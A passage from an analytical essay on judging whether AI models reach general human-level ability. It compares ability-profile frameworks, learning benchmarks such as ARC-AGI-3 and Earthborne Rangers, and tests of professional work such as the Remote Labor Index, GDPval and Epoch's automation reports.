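| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These figures are out of date. The definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so there is no official profile of any model from this year, and GPT-5.5's result on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that at least the reasoning score would now be higher. The table is still useful for comparing how different abilities changed. Between 2023 and 2025, the best programming scores rose from almost nothing to about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified, and the total score in the table doubled. Memory storage stayed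 at zero over the same period, so whatever made the models so much better at programming did not give them this ability.

A model can do well on programming benchmarks without long-term memory because the tasks rarely need it. Developers of coding agents put the relevant code and the model's own notes into its context window, the text it can use at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to make up for a weakness. It works for a repair that takes an hour, but they argue that it becomes inefficient and unreliable when a job depends on weeks of experience.

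*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) goes through GPT-5's gaps. Khoja, who helped write the definition, expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of them. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for instance, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. He thought the exception, long-term memory storage, would require a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. He gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

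Their discussion of reasoning also casts doubt on the lab's abstract reasoning scale. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes, models did worse than most people when they saw the images. When they got the same puzzles as written descriptions, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Describing a puzzle in words may solve part of it, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. Still, if the main difficulty is seeing the shapes, a scale defined by three visual puzzle benchmarks partly measures visual perception, and the models may reason better than their place on it suggests.

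### What an average hides

Adding up ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Here are two invented models with five abilities each, where 100 is the level of a well-educated adult:

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Reasoning | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Vision | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Long-term memory storage | 70 | 0 | 0 |
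| Average | 70 | 70 | 78 |
| Weakest ability | 70 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same average score, though only A retains anything between conversations. A year later, B looks clearly better than A on average but still retains nothing. B would probably score higher than A on a benchmark of short programming tasks, where reading and reasoning matter more than memory.

If the weakest ability sets the score, B gets zero. This rule exposes the gap, but it ignores a year of real progress in reasoning and vision. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* looks for a compromise in a family of averages:

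M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores on *n* abilities, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

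GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average (p = 1), 16% with the geometric mean (p = 0) and 0% with the harmonic mean (p = −1). The paper's 58% is one point above the official figure. Averaging the scores over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24%.

These lower figures look more exact than they are. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, and GPT-5 gets 16% only because the calculation replaces its zero for memory storage with one millionth. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would give about 8%. If GPT-5 had scored 3 out of 10 for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen to about 54%, while its ordinary total would have risen only from 57 to 60. The choice of formula therefore greatly affects how close to human level a model appears.

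Whether a model's overall score is the average across abilities or its lowest score has no effect on whether it has reached general parity. No ability can score above 100%, so the average can be 100% only if every ability is at 100%, and then the lowest score is too. The two formulas give different results only for models that fall short, which makes thresholds just below 100% risky. A model could average 95% with full marks in nine abilities and half marks in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

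### Google DeepMind's framework

A profile also needs a human standard for each ability, and the standard behind the published totals is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that a proficient, well-educated person can do, and leave each grader to judge whether a model can do them. They did not give the full set of tasks to a group of people. Full marks also require mastery of everything on the list, which many university graduates would not achieve.

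*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Programming falls under several of these, with understanding code under perception, writing it under generation and knowledge of it under memory.

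In the proposed comparison, researchers first test a system on private tasks for each ability. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system beats at each ability.

This would specify which people models are compared with, and under which conditions, far better than the other two schemes do, but so far it is only a plan. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design tests for five of the abilities.

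They consider a system that falls below the human median in even one ability to have significant weaknesses. This rule is harsh because most people would fail it. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median in all ten. A model at the 40th percentile for attention is no less general than the average adult. But a model that learns less from a month's experience than 99% of adults has a different kind of weakness, because almost everyone can learn from experience to a useful degree. A fairer test of parity would require a system to be around the median overall and to reach, in every ability, a level that nearly all adults reach.

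### Whether human categories fit machines

All three comparisons can mislead if, as Sühr and colleagues warn, scores on human tests mean something different for machines. They want tests developed specifically for AI. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) gives the example of processing speed, which is related to intelligence in people but depends partly on hardware in a computer, where it may have nothing to do with how well the system thinks. Yet speed is worth a tenth of the total in the Hendrycks definition, and GPT-5 got only 3 points out of 10 for it.

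*A bad definition of AGI* makes a related objection to the test of long-term memory, which did not allow external tools and so made a score of zero unsurprising. The test did allow GPT-5 to write out its reasoning step by step, which could equally count as using a strength in writing to cover for a weakness in logic. The essay finds no clear principle for allowing one and forbidding the other. It warns that we could live for a century with systems that are obviously AGIs but still fail the definition.

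Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter in machines, and that machines will probably have abilities people lack. But they hold that a system that is worse than people at any one of the ten abilities "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

These positions are compatible because they concern different uses of the list. A list of human abilities is probably wrong as a theory of how a language model works, and a better theory might look quite different. The ADeLe Team, for instance, rates how much each task demands of 18 abilities and compares those demands with a model's ability profile. Given one task that a model can do and one that it can't, both of a kind new to the method, this comparison correctly predicts which one the model can do about 80% of the time. The study covered no model newer than early 2025. Still, accurate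 prediction is a better reason to trust a set of categories than the fact that they describe people. The team also reports that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as researchers check how well they predict results.

Anyone who claims that a system matches people across the board has chosen people as the standard, and so cannot leave out the abilities at which the system does badly. Aguilera Briones notes that taking the list of abilities from existing psychology has the advantage that a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable subset. The choice of tests and weights can still introduce bias, so he wants researchers to disclose those decisions. Someone who considers human categories irrelevant to machines can consistently say that a model is extremely capable, or more useful than a person, but not that it has reached human level in general.

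The complaint about tools is stronger. If general parity depends on what a system can do, not how it does it, there is no reason to forbid a model from keeping notes, since people keep them too. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give people the same ones, though they admit that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if everyone can look up the answers. A fair test of long-term memory might have a model and a group of new employees work on the same project for a month, with whatever notes they like, and then measure what each had learned. A model that did as well as the employees would have the ability, even if it stored everything in a text file.

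## Learning an unfamiliar task: ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers

Having models and new employees work on the same project for a month would be slow and expensive. Two benchmarks from 2026 test learning on a smaller scale by giving models games they are unlikely to have seen before.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet set out the reasoning behind such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks. A high score shows skill, but developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge of the task, and the system may still be unable to handle anything different. Chollet therefore wants tests to account for the prior knowledge and experience behind a score.

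Suppose two systems both solve 80% of the tasks on a programming benchmark, but one practised on 200 similar tasks and the other on 2 million. If each were then given 200 examples of a newly invented programming language, the first would probably learn it much better, even though their benchmark scores are the same.

Developers can train models in programming more easily than in most fields. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives two conditions under which current models can automate work in a field. The model must already know enough about the field, and there must be a way to verify solutions to the field's tasks. Programming meets both conditions unusually well. Developers can also produce millions of training examples by having a model invent programming tasks, solve them and check the solutions.

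*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That is enough for general parity, because well-educated adults can learn unfamiliar things, so a system that matches them must be able to as well.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In Chollet's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games instead.

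A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. No instructions explain what the keys do, what the player controls or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, so the player has to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

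The score for a completed level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25%. Credit for beating people is capped, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. If a model matches people on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or 32%.

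For the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten first-time players tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, h is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

So the average person would score below 100%. If four out of ten people finish a level, a player who matches the median of those four has done better than about eight of the ten. When the foundation says that humans can solve all the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that most people could solve them all.

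The score also doesn't account for thinking time or cost, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. A model can consider thousands of moves without lowering its score, as long as it doesn't make them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 to run on the 55 games used to test commercial models, or about $340 a game if it played each one once. The human participants earned roughly $20 or less per game.

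### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. A month before the launch, the best model on SWE-bench Verified had scored 80.9%. So leading models could do well on a standard programming benchmark and fail almost completely at games that people learned in minutes.

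Under the launch rules, models got a short prompt telling them to win, had no outside tools, and carried only their own replies from one turn to the next. The foundation wanted to exclude harnesses, another name for scaffolds, because a harness can contain its designers' strategies for the games. In one trial, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

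Some of the failure was nevertheless due to the set-up. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories (compaction). Under the official rules, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. The difference is large, as the figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show:

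| Model | Released | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions people had, since people remember why they made their last move. The adapter also gives the model no advice about the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort without the adapter. Remembering its earlier work evidently helped the model more than thinking longer about each move.

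TNW also corrects a widespread comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which had appeared in its own coverage too. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still an eightfold increase.

Scores of 100% on the 25 public games mean much less, because anyone can study those games in advance. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on them from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another 100% from July.

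GPT-6 Astra's method suggests that programming ability may help with learning. According to ARC Prize, the model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan moves. On 96% of levels, it took fewer actions than the median person. This approach suits a small world with exact rules because a model can represent such a world much like a program. It would be harder to use in an office, where the rules are vague and colleagues don't always follow them.

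Other models remain far behind. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Even if a better harness tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score, it would still be under 8%. A model can be good at working out rules from examples and still be very poor at exploring an unfamiliar game.

### Practising a board game

An ARC-AGI-3 game usually takes people a few minutes. Learning a job takes much longer and involves doing similar work repeatedly. Epoch AI's EBR-bench comes closer to testing this by having a model repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and that it needs little spatial reasoning. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play once through the part of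 the game used in the benchmark.

The model gets the rules, a card lookup tool and a map, and can keep written notes. It has to discover the 21 objectives that count towards its score. It now plays ten times by default. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the better of the last two is its score. To measure learning, Epoch also gives the model only two playthroughs, with no practice, and compares the results:

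learning score = best of two after eight practice games − best of two without practice

A model that completes 12 objectives after practice and 8 without it has a learning score of 4. A model that completes 15 in both cases is better at the game but has learned nothing from practising.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that AI models showed almost no improvement at Earthborne Rangers over as many as 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all achieved far fewer than the 20 objectives that one expert player had achieved. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

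The models kept making the same mistakes. In Earthborne Rangers, damage (called "fatigue") removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, so a day lasted about 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, so their days lasted fewer than eight rounds, compared with about five for random play. The two models also tried few kinds of deck, even though most of their games were for practice and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

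Poor note-taking was only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide later helped more.

### Later results and the human comparison

By autumn the models were doing much better. According to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's makers, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Epoch then banned the card, although its best human player had used it too. The ban makes the test a better measure of broad skill at the game, but finding such a card is also a form of learning.

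Practice also began to help. When outside auditors reviewed the benchmark in July, the models' learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one set-up, and other leading models had gained two or three. Opus 5.5's gain may be partly luck, because it comes from one of several set-ups and Epoch now runs each set-up only five times. Still, the July finding that models learn almost nothing from repeated play is out of date.

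It is less clear how this compares with people. Epoch recruited 15 people from its benchmark makers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. Some participants had played the game before, so they were not a sample of ordinary beginners. Epoch now reports that leading models score above the median participant on average and occasionally match the best.

That comparison measures skill, and the evidence on learning is weaker. Epoch could not retest people as beginners once they had practised, so it compared their last two games with their first two. The players knew the early games did not count, which may have made their improvement look larger. For these reasons, the models' learning scores cannot be compared directly with the players'.

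Ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. Epoch found that giving models 18 playthroughs instead of ten brought little further benefit, and in September it stopped giving them the extra eight. Current models may gain more from extra practice, but the benchmark does not test whether they could keep improving for months.

### Prior knowledge and written notes

People bring relevant experience to these games. An adult who has played video games expects a key press to move something and later levels to build on earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation limited the knowledge its games require, but players can still use what they already know.

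This makes it hard to measure pure learning efficiency, as Chollet wants to do. It matters less for judging general parity, because the comparison is with an educated adult who can draw on everything they know, so a model may use its background knowledge too. The exception is training on close copies of the test, because then the task is no longer unfamiliar.

Models can also use written notes as memory, as people do, but EBR-bench results suggest that the hard part is using them well. In July, models could take notes but gained almost nothing from practice. By October, better models were gaining several objectives. The auditors, Generality Labs, had found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants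 to measure.

That seems right for judging whether a model could learn a job, because an employer can give a new employee a notebook but usually expects them to know what to write in it.

### How long a test stays unfamiliar

The best AI systems now score above 95% on all three ARC tests, and once they began to make progress, each test took them less time than the last. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for about five years, until 2024. The best models now score 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, and by November 2026 the best model scored 95.8%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, though part of that increase came from a change of harness.

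Models may have become better at learning in general, or their training may have covered this kind of task. The foundation believes that such training explains some of the progress on the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to numbers by the colours the benchmark usually assigns them, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. Its training data had evidently included a good deal of similar material.

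Specialised systems have also done well. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, and a system by Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Such a small model is very unlikely to have general human-level ability. As with chess, a task designed to require general intelligence turned out to be solvable without it.

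But the rise on ARC-AGI-3 probably reflects some general improvement too. Its private games are designed to differ from the public ones, which makes them harder to train for, and leading models improved at Earthborne Rangers over the same period. Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise each explanation accounts for.

So a high score on a single test of novelty is weak evidence that a model can learn any unfamiliar task. Aguilera Briones raises a similar concern, that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Low scores can also mislead. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a model's score depends partly on the harness.

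A better approach is to run models on a series of tests newer than they are, so that developers have had no chance to respond to them. A system with general parity should do about as well as people the first time, whatever the task. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low scores at launch partly reflect how the designers choose tasks. The scores are still evidence of a gap, but they exaggerate how far behind models are on unfamiliar tasks in general. To estimate the general gap, researchers would have to choose tasks by trying them only on people, and then run the models.

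The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. If existing models matched people on it at launch, that would be better evidence of general learning ability than GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

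## Professional work outside programming

Several groups have given models work that people do for a living, in fields such as design, law and finance, and compared the results with what professionals produce. Unlike games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, which can show whether a model learns something new, these tasks result in work that an employer or client could use if it is done well. If human-level programming came with general human-level ability, a model that outscores programmers on coding tests should also do much of this work to a professional standard.

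### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a small trial from February 2026, in which the researcher Anson Ho asked AI agents to do parts of his job. The agents failed every task, though he expected them to succeed by the end of the decade. Epoch AI has since turned the idea into a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports.

The October round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

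*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well AI models did on Epoch's tasks. Epoch graded the results by hand, using a rubric of what it expects from an employee's work. A model's score is the share of rubric items it meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information in its chart, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

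In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But none of the six models met the full employee standard on any task.

That last result understates what models can do, because Epoch drops tasks once models can do them. Epoch removed a basic charting task in October, after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that step. The standard is also high enough that a new employee's first attempt might well fall short, and few well-educated adults could meet it in both graphic design and data centre research.

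The 17-point gap is more informative because the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Based on the index alone, one would expect them to do this work about equally well. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, chance could account for several of those points, but probably not all 17.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

One of the October tasks was to run a pilot experiment, a small trial that helps researchers decide whether a larger study is worthwhile. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, but it gave them too small a token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce. As a result, the tested model could not return any answer in 22% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

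A researcher who saw that many blank answers would probably open a few of the runs, notice that the text stopped at the limit, and start again with a higher one. Counting blank answers as wrong can reverse a conclusion about which model is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model X gets 80% of questions right when it finishes, but reasons at such length that 40% of its runs hit the limit. Model Y gets only 60% right when it finishes, but only 4% of its runs hit the limit. The average share of blank runs is 22%, as in the real experiment. X then scores 48% and Y scores 58%, so the weaker model appears better.

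Software tests would not catch a badly chosen limit, because the program would still run without an error. A write-up of the experiment could also earn most of the marks on a rubric by being clear, well organised and correctly calculated, even if its main conclusion was false.

Some rubric items also take more work than others. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may be meeting the easier ones, since they can propose promising research directions but struggle to turn them into runnable experiments. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours and has 20 rubric items. A model's draft meets 13 of them, or 65%, but these are the easy ones, which would have taken the employee four hours. The employee still needs six hours for the other seven and perhaps an hour to find out which seven they are, so the draft saves three hours out of ten. It saves even less if a token budget spoiled the data,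 because the employee has to rerun the experiment and rewrite the results.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures only whether a finished product is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete on the website Upwork. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that 358 freelancers did the projects, which were worth $144,000. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists software development, architecture, data analysis and video animation among the 23 fields.

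An agent gets the client's brief and input files, such as photographs of a set of earbuds from which it must build a 3D model and five animations. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The evaluators, three per project in the original study, were told to think like a reasonable client. Since they inspect the work in a web viewer, the index includes only projects that people can judge by looking or listening, which tilts it towards multimedia. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe these rules in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

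At launch, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). According to Scale AI, the early successes were mostly sound effects, logos and other things an agent could create from a short prompt, plus some reports. Agents usually failed when they had to edit existing material or follow a precise brief with many steps.

By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

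| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder and others reported a rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that earlier figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing.

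Human level here is an automation rate well below 100%. If a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project, evaluators would prefer each freelancer's work about equally often, so the second would match or beat the first on only somewhat more than half of the projects. Fable 5's 15.8% is still far below that, but the gap is smaller than the gap to 100%.

The acceptance rate can also rise sixfold in nine months without the work becoming six times better. Suppose that the quality of an agent's projects is normally distributed, with an average of 65 points and a standard deviation of 15, and that clients accept anything above 90. They would accept about 5% of the projects. If the average rose to 82, they would accept about 30%. The acceptance rate can therefore stay near zero through years of real improvement and then climb quickly, and the typical rejected project may now be better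 than a rate of 15.8% suggests.

The rejected work often looks nearly acceptable at first glance. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but on closer inspection the prongs were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures.

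Software can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its total for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' total. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

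Agents succeed less often on METR's software tasks when the tasks take people longer, but their success rates on the Remote Labor Index are flat or rise slightly with human time. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Even a long time horizon on software tasks therefore does not show which freelance projects a model can do.

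### GDPval

The results look very different on OpenAI's GDPval, which also compares models with professionals. OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy, choosing ones in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, which take a professional about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a spreadsheet with a price quote for medical equipment that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

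Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, which Brand and Burnham combine into a score of 74%. Stronger models have come out since and would probably score higher.

If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the time, and so win or tie 57%. The model won or tied 74%, so the experts already preferred its work overall to that of the professionals it was compared with. This is some of the best evidence for the level claim, because it covers dozens of occupations and uses people as the standard. But it is unclear how closely the experts' judgments match those of paying customers, and how much good presentation swayed them. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast about a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can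 look up what happened.

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both scores measure the share of work judged at least as good as a professional's. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and other office documents, while the index's tasks mostly require images, animations, sound and 3D models. A claim that AI does professional work at a human level can therefore be roughly right for some jobs and badly wrong for others.

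### Work with full instructions and work without

In both tests, the model is given all the information it needs, whereas people in most offices have to find some of it themselves. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor that Brand and Burnham also reviewed, puts the relevant documents in a file system full of duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. A model might have to work out which files concern a particular company before calculating what its shareholders would receive if it became a property trust.

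| Test | Origin of the tasks | Information supplied | Average human time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | written by professionals | only what is needed | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | past freelance jobs | only what is needed | 29 hours | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | much more than is needed | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) |
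| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's own work | what a new employee would get | not given | about 82% of the rubric, no task to full standard (November 2026) |

The table does not show that models do well until they have to look for information, though GDPval and APEX-Agents alone might suggest it. The lowest score is on the Remote Labor Index, where the instructions are complete, and the APEX-Agents tasks were revised to make them harder for models. Grading also differs, since GDPval and the index compare whole products, while an AI judge checks APEX-Agents answers against a list of facts. To measure the effect of missing context, researchers would have to give models the same task with and without that context, as Xuan did for one model in a simulated software company.

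None of these tests lets the model ask the client questions or revise its work after comments, as people routinely do. Brand and Burnham therefore think even a perfect score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. They expect models that score highly to change office work much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning and checking.

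### Is the best programmer also the best at other work?

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, introduced its own benchmark in November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they chose fields where they expect the best models to earn the most money and left out government, real estate and insurance, so the scores are not meant to represent the whole economy. The best model scored only 12% at launch, and GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%.

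Kan and colleagues judged GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, so an employer who looked only at programming would not have picked it. Lee's figures for GPT-6 Astra showed the same split in Epoch's index. This matters because SemiAnalysis is a commercial analyst with a benchmark to promote, while Epoch has no stake in GDPx.

On Epoch's own office tasks, however, Fable 5.2 easily beat GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude models have usually been strong in software. Someone choosing by programming ability would probably have picked the better model for Epoch's tasks but the worse one for GDPx. The GDPx result is less certain, because Astra led by about six of the 206 tasks and safety filters, which block some requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, lowered both models' scores. Programming ability gives little reliable guidance about which leading model is better at other work.

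### Failures of ability, tools and access

Some failures have causes outside the model. When a safety filter blocks a biology task, the failure is not evidence of whether the model could have done it. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, would not run on the Linux desktop they used. Some agents had to use a separate video generator that couldn't draw text properly, and its errors counted against them.

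Better tools did not solve the problem for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the developers installed more software and considerably extended the time limit. In the July round, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip when a task needed one. Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5 under those conditions, so the models themselves must account for much of the remaining gap with freelancers. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, but the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them.

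The July agents also worked with a critic, a second agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes. This improved the results, because the first agents had overrated their work and could fix some of its faults once the critic pointed them out. Hong noticed a related weakness in Epoch's November round, where models preferred their own output to better work by people. Missing software can't explain that preference or the token budget, since GPT-6 Astra chose the budget itself and could see the blank answers.

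Some cases are harder to classify. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) describes Ho's February trial, in which Claude had to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. Claude could not download or select the text, so it began copying one paragraph at a time. Ho stopped it when it later decided to take screenshots of every page and have software read the words off them. The failure is not evidence about Claude's writing, but it counts as a missing ability for general parity, because a person with the same browser would have finished in a few minutes and nearly every office job involves operating ordinary software. Computer use has improved a great deal since then. GPT-6 Astra now wins 98% of its games at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy game it plays by clicking on the screen.

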